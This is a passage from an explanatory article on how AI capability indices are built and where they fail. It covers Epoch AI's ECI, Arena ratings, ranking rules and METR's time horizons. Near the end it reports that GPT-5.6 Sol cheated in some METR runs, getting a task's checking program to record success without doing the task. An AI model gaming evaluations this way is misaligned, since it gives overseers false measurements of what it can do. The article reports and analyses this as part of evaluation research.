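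The next step is to measure how well a set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fits the data. Least squares adds up the squared differences between predicted and observed scores. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the full quantity that the older method minimises:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} (\hat p_n - p_n)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_m C_m^2 + \sum_b D_b^2 + \sum_b \alpha_b^2\Big)$$

Here $\hat p_n$ is the predicted and $p_n$ the observed value of score $n$, and there are $N$ scores, $M$ models and $B$ benchmarks. The factor $\lambda$ is 0.1 divided by $M + 2B - 2$, the number of unknowns left after the anchor benchmark fixes two. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, this leaves 253 unknowns, so the 1,324 scores provide about five observations for each.

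Under this rule, a miss of five points counts the same at an expected score of 50% as at 97%, although scores near the ceiling have much less room to vary. The Bayesian fit deals with this by treating each score as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for values between 0 and 1. Its mean is the score $\mu$ that the equation predicts, and its standard deviation is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

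The noise level $\sigma_b$ differs between benchmarks, so the fit can rely less on erratic ones. If $\sigma_b$ is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% and 4.4 points at 95%. The noise includes both luck and differences that a single capability number can't capture, such as a model being unusually good at one kind of task. Even a benchmark with thousands of questions can therefore have a large $\sigma_b$.

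A beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI changes those scores to 0.001 and 0.999. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. This is plausible because, in the formula, a score's effect on the estimate depends on the logarithm of its odds, which is 6.9 at 99.9% and 9.2 at 99.99%. Moving the upper limit closer to 100% would raise the estimated capability of a model with perfect scores, even though its answers were the same.

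Both methods also need a way to keep estimates from becoming extreme. If a model scored 100% on every test, for example, raising its estimated capability would always improve the fit. The least-squares method penalises large values through the second part of its formula. With the paper's data, the penalty is a tenth of the average squared parameter. (Epoch AI says it includes the penalty to make fitting more efficient.) The Bayesian method uses priors, which are distributions that describe which values are plausible before seeing the data. The priors for capability and difficulty are nearly uninformative, with every value from −50 to 50 on the internal scale equally likely. The priors for slopes and noise levels are hierarchical, so the method estimates from all benchmarks how much these values usually vary. It then pulls the estimates for a benchmark with few scores towards the typical value.

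Least squares returns a single best value for each unknown. To estimate the uncertainty, Ho and colleagues moved one model's capability until the loss rose by 5%. This shows roughly which values are poorly determined, but it doesn't give probabilities. The Bayesian fit instead returns thousands of draws, each a complete set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that is plausible given the data. Epoch AI converts each draw to the ECI scale, publishes the average as the model's ECI, and gives the 5th to 95th percentile range as a 90% credible interval.

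With the new method, the share of draws in which one model is ahead of another is also the probability that it is more capable, provided that the equation holds and that these are the right tests to use. In September 2026, before the change of method, Epoch AI published only separate intervals, putting o1 at 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7) and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). These intervals overlap, but a reader can't work out from them how likely it is that o1 is the better model.

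### The fit infers the weights but not the choice of tests

A latent-trait model has no table of weights, but tests still differ in influence. Each score implies a capability, namely the one at which the benchmark's curve passes through that score. The least-squares estimate for a model is roughly an average of these implied capabilities, with weights proportional to

$$\big[\alpha_b\,p(1-p)\big]^2$$

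where the expression in brackets is the steepness of the benchmark's curve at the model's position. For a model at ECI 145.4, ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much as WeirdML. For a model at 165, it's the other way round, and WeirdML counts about twelve times as much as ARC-AGI. A saturated benchmark thus loses most of its influence on new models without anyone removing it, while it continues to help place the old ones. The Bayesian fit expects less noise near 0 and 100%, so it gives extreme scores more influence than this formula implies.

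People still choose which benchmarks go into the model, and the capability it estimates is whatever those benchmarks have in common. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, scores must lie between 0 and 1, which excludes tests with Elo-style ratings such as WebDev Arena, and Epoch AI added some older benchmarks to cover a wider range of difficulty. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

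Ho and colleagues checked how much the selection of benchmarks mattered by randomly dropping some and refitting the model 100 times. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. To look for signs that developers had trained for particular tests, they took benchmarks from 2024 onwards and compared nine on which a leading developer had reported results with ten on which none had. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the first set, which is less than three months of progress, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. These results are reassuring, but both checks used only tests already in the collection, so they can't show whether adding many tests of a kind it lacks would change the results.

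There is a further problem with how ECI counts tests. Standard item response theory (IRT) uses the answers to individual questions. A common version gives each question $i$ its own difficulty $b_i$ and slope $a_i$, and the probability that test-taker $m$ with ability $\theta_m$ answers it correctly is

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a_i[\theta_m - b_i]\big)$$

ECI applies the same formula to whole benchmarks. For example, each model gets one average score for the roughly 16,000 questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Ho and colleagues chose this approach because they wanted to include a wide variety of tests, and results for individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks.

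As they point out, splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions and answers are the same. Suppose a model scores 50% on a coding test with a difficulty of 140 and 50% on a mathematics test with a difficulty of 150, and both tests have a slope of 0.08. Least squares gives a capability of 145. If the coding test's makers had published it as two tests, and the model scored 50% on each half, the estimate would fall to about 143. The Bayesian fit also uses one score per benchmark, so it has the same flaw.

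With question-level data, relabelling questions would make no difference. But a benchmark's influence would then grow with its number of questions, so without a correction MMLU would far outweigh the few dozen problems of FrontierMath Tier 4. An index with fixed, hand-chosen category weights avoids both problems, but someone has to justify the weights.

### Does one capability explain the scores?

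The ECI equation implies that two models with the same capability should get the same score on any given benchmark, apart from noise. Ho and colleagues say that this isn't true and that they assumed it for simplicity, so the important question is how far real scores depart from it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that in psychology, general intelligence refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to how many abilities someone has. The same idea can be applied to benchmarks.

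They correlate quite strongly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, predicted scores explained on average 71% of the variance in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. (A straight line cut off at 0 and 100% worked about as well as the S-curve.)

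However, some of the errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and models like Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that involve images.

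Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for such patterns. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The analysis used benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. Because the method needs a complete table, Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models.

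The first component captured about half of the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, so it looks like a general capability. The second was barely larger than expected from random data of the same shape. It gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of video, visual physics and advanced mathematics. Its five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and its five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The remaining components were no larger than noise. However, filling in missing scores from similar models may have made the data look more orderly than they are and hidden smaller patterns.

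A dominant first component could reflect either a single underlying ability that improves everything when it improves, or many separate abilities that developers all work on because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, since newer models would be better at nearly all tests. Epoch AI sees the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

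A high ECI suggests that a model will also do well on kinds of tasks the index doesn't cover if there is one underlying ability, but it is much weaker evidence of this if developers improve each skill separately.

### Separate values for each domain

Domain-specific ECIs are a partial remedy. Epoch AI keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability by least squares, using only its scores in one domain. A model needs at least two scores in that domain. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160, but less well than such a model on other tests.

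Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) applied this to Anthropic's models in May. In most generations, the models' values were above their general ECI for software and below it for mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, as it was less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile, leading in mathematics but not in software.

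These values can't show whether models are improving faster in one domain than in another. Epoch AI puts every domain on the general scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Both domains would therefore show a gain of 20 points between those two models even if mathematical ability had improved twice as fast as software ability.

The choice of anchors makes this worse. Both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are among the five most Claude-like models in the component analysis, and GPT-5 is among the five least Claude-like, so the two anchors have nearly opposite specialisations. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet is better at software than its general capability implies and GPT-5 is worse, the real gap between them in software is smaller than 20 points. Rescaling stretches that gap to 20 points and the distances between all other models by the same factor.

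What the general ECI measures depends heavily on which benchmarks it includes. It contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a large advance in cybersecurity alone would hardly change a model's score. To calculate a Cyber ECI, Epoch AI had to add 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and run a separate joint fit. Some models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a Cyber ECI but no general one.

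### Four capabilities instead of one

A single scale fails more obviously when it includes people as well as AI models, because no one order of difficulty fits both groups. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many AI models show the reverse.

A rebuild of ECI from late August 2026 therefore gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. It covers AI models and nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark has four positive loadings, which determine how much each ability counts on that test. In the standard form of such a model, the expected score is

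$$\gamma_b + (1-\gamma_b)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\right)$$

where $\theta_{mk}$ is ability $k$ of test-taker $m$, $a_{bk}$ is the loading, $d_b$ is the difficulty and $\gamma_b$ is the score from guessing. As in a weighted average, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A version in which a benchmark required all its abilities at once failed to produce a stable fit.

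The four abilities that emerged correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. Leading AI models were above every human group on scientific knowledge, but below the experts on abstract puzzles. The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did. That isn't surprising because the data include people, and it doesn't show that AI models alone need four scales.

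The results also varied between runs. Only 6% of the table had scores, and the fit had to estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs found different sets of abilities. The builders then required that experts be at least as good as less skilled groups at everything, but still got two competing solutions. The runs agreed on the four abilities only after the builders also assumed that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller AI models differently, mainly on agentic tasks.

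The fourth ability may not be a real skill. The eight tests that define it most clearly have no results for models released after mid-2024, so it partly separates old models from new ones by which tests people ran on them. With data this sparse, adding dimensions replaces one strong assumption with several others.

### Evidence from individual questions

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used much denser data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where more than 4,000 openly available models had taken the same six benchmarks. The data were answers to individual questions, marked right or wrong. The researchers drew repeated random samples of the questions to test six hypotheses about the hidden factors behind the answers.

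The table gives three measures for each structure. RMSEA measures how badly the structure reproduces the correlations between questions, so lower is better. AUC is the probability that the structure predicts a higher chance of being right for a held-out right answer than for a held-out wrong one, and guessing at random would score 0.5. The last column is the average error of these predictions.

| Structure | RMSEA | AUC | Average error |
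|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per benchmark, all independent | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| A general factor acting through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| One factor per benchmark, with correlations | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| A general factor plus independent benchmark factors (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

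Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure, in which performance on a question depends on a general ability and on one specific to its benchmark. A single factor does fairly well, but the bifactor structure does better on all three measures. The last structure reproduces the correlations best but predicts new answers poorly, which suggests that it is overfitting the sample. In ECI, the benchmark-specific ability would mostly be counted as noise.

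A single general score can't show trade-offs between specific abilities. The leaderboard lists some models with a chat template, which usually means they were trained to follow instructions. After controlling for size and other characteristics, these models did much better than the others on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of instruction following, but worse on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests less formal reasoning.

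All six structures also underestimated how strongly answers to questions from different benchmarks were related. Such models assume that, after accounting for ability, success on one question is unrelated to success on another. If that assumption is wrong, the data contain less independent evidence than the number of questions suggests, and calculated uncertainties may be too small.

Hardy and colleagues also compared the leaderboard's ranking with one based on the general factor. The two were similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the models in the top 1% stayed in that group. Separating the general factor doesn't explain all of this change, because the same fit also adjusted for model size, tuning and submitter. Many models on the leaderboard are also fine-tuned or merged versions of a few base models,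 so its top places are probably more crowded and easier to reshuffle than those of an index of separately trained models.

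## Head-to-head ratings, rankings and task length

ECI has to estimate test difficulty from the scores. Head-to-head ratings avoid this by comparing models with each other, so they work even without an answer key. Rankings need only the order of the models on each test, and a time horizon measures task difficulty by how long the tasks take people.

### From a rating gap to a chance of winning

The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a rating $R$. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other:

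$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

If A's rating is 100 points above B's, then $10^{-100/400} \approx 0.56$, and A's chance of winning is $1/1.56$, or 64%. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. The formula is the ECI curve with the opponent's rating in place of the benchmark's difficulty and the same slope for every pair. As with ECI, only differences between ratings are meaningful, and the 400 is a convention that sets the size of a point.

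In chess, a player's rating changes after every game by $K(S - P)$, where $K$ is a constant, $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $P$ is the player's predicted chance of winning. With $K = 32$, a player who had a 64% chance gains about 12 points for winning and loses about 20 for losing. Recent games therefore count most, which suits people, whose strength changes. An AI model with fixed weights doesn't change in strength between contests, so there is no reason to favour recent results.

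The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, uses the same win probability but fits all the results at once. It chooses the ratings that make the observed results most probable, by maximising

$$\sum_{\text{contests}} \ln P(\text{winner beats loser})$$

The order of the contests no longer matters. The fit also accounts for the strength of each model's opponents, which a plain win percentage doesn't, and it can compare models that have never been matched directly. For example, if A beats C 64% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, A is rated 100 points above C and B is rated 200 points above C. B is therefore 100 points above A and should beat it 64% of the time.

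That prediction fails if the results form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. One number per model can't represent a cycle, so the order of two systems can depend on a third. *Better than Average* (2021), a paper on comparing language systems, gives an example in which system A scores 1, 2 and 3 on three test items and system B scores 2, 3 and 1. B wins on two of the three items, so it gets the higher rating. If a system C scores 3, 1 and 2, it beats B on two items but loses to A on two, and all three ratings become equal. (The paper prints C's scores as 3, 2 and 1, but the example only works with the last two swapped.) A search of the paper's real data found no such case with more than 10 test items, so this seems to be a minor problem for ratings based on thousands of contests.

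### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known ratings of AI models come from Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's FAQ, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. Arena first used Elo, then switched to Bradley–Terry. It can also include features of the answers' style in the fit, so that a model gains less from presentation.

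A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. Against evenly matched opponents, 1,000 votes determine a win rate to within about 3 percentage points, which corresponds to about 22 rating points. Small differences in rank therefore mean little until a model has many more votes.

A 100-point lead on Arena means that visitors would prefer the leading model's answer about 64% of the time, over the mix of prompts they type. It doesn't mean that either answer is good, since visitors may be choosing between two bad ones. It also doesn't measure what visitors can't judge from two answers on a screen, such as whether a medical claim is true or whether a program will still work inside a larger one. If every model improved by the same amount, the gaps between them wouldn't change. Arena's ratings can show progress only by comparing new models with old ones, so it matters how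 the site chooses models and when it retires them.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited Arena for the period from January 2024 to April 2025. They combined public voting data, the leaderboard's history and battles they collected from the site. The data covered about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its competitors. Arena also has commercial interests, because it sells evaluations to AI developers.

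The main complaint was about private testing, which let a developer submit several unreleased versions of a model under code names and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and found none from academic labs.

Publishing the best of several results inflates the published rating, because the highest result is likely to have been lucky, and the size of this effect depends on the number of votes. With 3,000 votes per variant, the standard error of a rating is roughly 6 points, and the best of 50 identical variants would on average be rated about 14 points too high. In its reply to the audit, Arena estimates about 11 points for the same numbers of variants and votes, and says the effect disappears as new votes come in.

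Singh and colleagues got much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objects that they chose the spread between variants arbitrarily. Gains of that size require variants that really differ in how much visitors like them, so most of such a gain isn't luck, and new votes won't remove it. Arena thinks it is good for a developer to find the version its visitors prefer. But a developer who can test 20 versions still has an advantage over one who can test only one, and the testing selects for popularity on Arena.

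Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the site, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B got 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Arena correctly points out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. A 17-point gap corresponds to a win rate of only 52%. But this doesn't answer the complaint that some developers could choose the luckier result.

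Selection can lead to a rating for a model that differs from the released one, as happened with Meta's Llama 4. In April 2025, Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version that Meta had released for download, so that visitors could rate it separately.

The audit also looked at who benefits from the data, since a developer whose models appear more often gets more prompts from real users and can train on them. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for a model from the smaller company Reka. Google received an estimated 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that open models accounted for 40.9%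 of battles, not the 8.8% it understood the researchers to be claiming. The two figures differ mostly because the lower one leaves out models that anyone can download but whose training data or code are not open. In the published paper these account for another 29.7%, which brings the total for open models close to Arena's figure.

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data to estimate how much the data help. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena rejects the result as evidence about its own leaderboard because ArenaHard uses an AI judge and only 500 prompts. The result still suggests that training on this kind of prompt improves performance on similar prompts, and the gains on other tasks were limited. It is unclear how much such training would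 raise a rating based on human votes.

The last problem was the removal of models. Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing, and 64% of these were open models. Besides being a fairness problem, this can distort the ratings, because Bradley–Terry requires that a chain of contests link every pair of models under roughly comparable conditions. If Arena removes old models while visitors' prompts change, the old and new ratings depend on votes on different kinds of prompts.

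Arena has changed some of this. Its April 2026 policy allows every developer to test several unreleased variants and marks a model's score as preliminary until it has enough votes from after its release. A year earlier, Arena had planned to mark scores this way only for developers that tested more than 10 variants at once. It also keeps a public list of retired models and weights votes when fitting the ratings to correct for uneven sampling. But Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private result and to cap the number of variants, for example at three. Under the 2026 policy, private results still go only to the developer, who can withdraw a model during testing, and only Arena's capacity limits the number of variants. Votes cast after release correct ratings that were high by luck, but developers still benefit from testing many variants.

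### Mean win rates and Borda counts

Ratings summarise contests between two models at a time. The same idea also works with a table of benchmark scores, if each test counts as a contest between all the models that took it. For $M$ models and $n$ tests, the mean win rate of model $m$ is

$$W_m = \frac{1}{n(M-1)} \sum_{b=1}^{n} \big(\text{number of models that } m \text{ beats on test } b\big)$$

The sum is also the model's Borda count, from an eighteenth-century voting method in which the last candidate on a ballot gets 0 points, the next one up gets 1, and so on. Mean win rates and Borda counts therefore produce the same ranking when the data are complete and there are no ties.

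Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which covers many tasks and several measures for each, originally ranked models by mean win rate. This rule can combine accuracy, speed and fairness without anyone deciding how many seconds are worth a percentage point of accuracy. It also prevents a test with a wide spread of scores from dominating the result, which can happen in a weighted composite.

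The drawback is that the order of two models can depend on which other models are in the pool. Suppose A beats B on three tests and B beats A on two. Then a third model, C, joins:

| | Order on tests 1–3 | Order on tests 4–5 | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | A, B | B, A | 60% | 40% |
| With C | A, B, C | B, C, A | 60% | 70% |

B overtakes A, although neither model's scores have changed. On tests 4 and 5, C ranks between the two, so B now beats two models while A beats none. On tests 1 to 3, C loses to both and doesn't affect the gap between them. In effect, C has doubled the weight of the two tests that B wins. If C leaves the pool, A leads again.

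This also happens with real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 models from HELM's MMLU results by combining their ranks on accuracy, response time and answer length. On high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. The researchers then added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than any of the 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude 3 Opus dropped a place on speed and GPT-3.5 moved ahead of it overall. The researchers found reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects.

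HELM's Capabilities leaderboard, which launched in 2025, instead ranks models by their mean score after putting every score on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's mean score doesn't change when other models join or leave, and it reflects the size of the gaps between models. But averaging brings back the problem of making a point on one test comparable to a point on another.

A mean win rate of 70% means that a model beats 70% of the other models in the comparison, averaged across tests. The number is meaningful only relative to those models. As stronger models join, an old model's win rate falls, even though it can still do everything it could before.

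### The trade-off between diversity and stability

No other way of combining the orders fully solves this problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more candidates, no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent overall ranking while meeting three mild-sounding conditions: if every voter prefers one candidate to another, that candidate must rank higher overall; no single voter may decide everything; and the order of two candidates may depend only on how the voters rank those two. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies this theorem to AI models by treating tests as voters and models as candidates. Mean win rate violates the third condition.

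A majority vote on each pair of models satisfies it, but the results can form a cycle, which leaves no consistent overall ranking. On MMLU's formal logic questions, Gordienko and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Arrow's theorem establishes that failures are possible but not how bad they are in practice, so Zhang and Hardt measured them. They used eleven sets of tests that rank models by win rate, including three from HELM. For each set, they ranked the top 20% of models on their own, then searched the remaining 80% for the group that would change that order most if added. In over half of the sets, the worst addition moved some top model by at least half the length of the ranking. Because the search was for the most disruptive group, these figures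 describe what can happen rather than what usually does, though nobody designs a pool of models to keep the ranking stable.

Zhang and Hardt also measured diversity, meaning how much the rankings of the models differ between the tests in a set. It is 0 if all tests give the same order and 1 if the orders look random. Sets with more diverse tests were less stable, with a correlation of 0.61. This makes sense because adding a model can reverse the order of two others only if each beats the other on some tests. A benchmark made of one test copied a hundred times would be perfectly stable, but it would measure only one thing.

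Average scores have a similar trade-off. Adding extra models doesn't change the order of the others when they are ranked by average score, so Zhang and Hardt instead replaced some of the correct answers in a test with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that test without changing their order, which has the same effect as lowering the test's weight. Across seven widely used sets of tests, sensitivity to this change had a correlation of 0.96 with diversity. SuperGLUE, a fairly uniform collection of language tests, had a diversity of 0.13 and was quite stable. The more varied Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and reweighting its tests could reverse the order of 54% of pairs of models.

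Later work has looked for cases in which the trade-off is less severe. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must work for every possible pattern of rankings, but real tests don't produce every pattern. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting gives a consistent and stable ranking if the measures are single-peaked. This means the models can be arranged in one line so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. The line might run, for example, from small, fast models to large, accurate ones. They checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures from HELM's MMLU data, and the condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of them (41%). Anyone who has the scores can run this check before choosing a rule, but the result may change when new models are added.

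However, a stable ranking isn't necessarily a more informative one. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) took developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks, hid some of the benchmarks and tried to predict how models would rank on them. Using all the remaining benchmarks instead of a selection of ten raised the average rank correlation from 0.80 to 0.84 for the same models, so the wider range of tests had some predictive value. Lin and Lin also listed some benchmarks several times to see how much the copies would disturb the ranking. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places when every benchmark had equal weight, but only 0.63 places when benchmarks with similar descriptions shared their weight. Sharing weight makes it possible to include many tests without letting near-duplicates dominate, although it depends on the descriptions being a good guide to what the tests measure.

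### How METR measures task length

Ratings and win rates compare models only with other models, while METR's time horizon compares them with people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure for Time Horizon 1.1, the task set METR introduced in January 2026. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded.

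METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average to try them, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. For some tasks, METR relies on experts' estimates or on times from quality checks.

Next, METR gives the AI model a harness with tools and runs it six times on each task. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time $t$:

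$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because $p$ equals one half when $t = h$. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The log odds are $\beta(\ln h - \ln t)$, which has the same form as the ECI equation. But here task difficulty comes from human timings instead of the fit, and each model, rather than each test, has its own slope.

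The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate, which is $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. For example, if a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and $\beta = 1$, its 80% horizon is two hours, and it should succeed on 20% of 32-hour tasks. With a flatter curve, $\beta = 0.5$, the 80% horizon would be half an hour.

### What an hour of time horizon means

The hours in an eight-hour horizon describe the difficulty of the task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person who is new to the project. They don't describe how long a model works on its own, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Someone who already knows the project would often be faster than a newcomer, so METR thinks its human times are probably longer than experts would need in their usual jobs.

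A model does not necessarily have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate therefore depends both on which tasks a model can do and on how reliably it does them.

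METR's tasks also have to be single, coherent pieces of work. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide the problems among themselves. A long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals another problem.

METR's task-length figure can't cover kinds of work that differ from its test tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are too artificial for us to learn much about automation from them. Most don't involve other people, limited resources or mistakes with serious consequences, and all of them can be scored by a program. He also objects that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative sample. METR agrees with much of the first point. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the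 whole result than when a program scores it.

Witkin's objection about the sample matters more for the level of the horizons than for their trend. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would double too, but the horizons' doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the percentage error changed with task length, which is possible because few people attempt the longest tasks and METR counts only successful attempts.

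### Where METR's scale ran out

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models failed. METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in Time Horizon 1.1, but only 5 of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer. In its February progress report, METR already described the new set as "nearly saturated".

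If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% beyond the data, and the crossing point depends heavily on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent jump could therefore have been a statistical accident. When METR (2026) corrected an error in its fit, it also found that choices in the analysis that had made little difference to earlier models' estimates had begun to matter. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

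OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how unreliable they could be. In some runs the model cheated, which means that it got a task's program to record a success without doing the task as intended. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
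| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as either failure or success also requires a questionable assumption about whether the model could have done the task honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

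On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task set includes much longer tasks than the old one, and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is second-hand, and it isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures for GPT-5.6 Sol because the tasks have changed.

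The update also reports tests of work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Work like this is hard to put on a scale of task length, because timing a person doesn't determine what counts as success. Someone has to judge each result, and competent judges may disagree.

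## What each method does with missing scores

Most capability indices start from a table of models and tests that is largely empty. Ho and colleagues had scores for about 19% of their cells. Lin and Lin's table covers 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks, and scores published by developers fill 5,371 of its cells, or 10.3%. Every index needs a rule for the empty cells, even if the rule is to ignore them.

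### Four models and three tests

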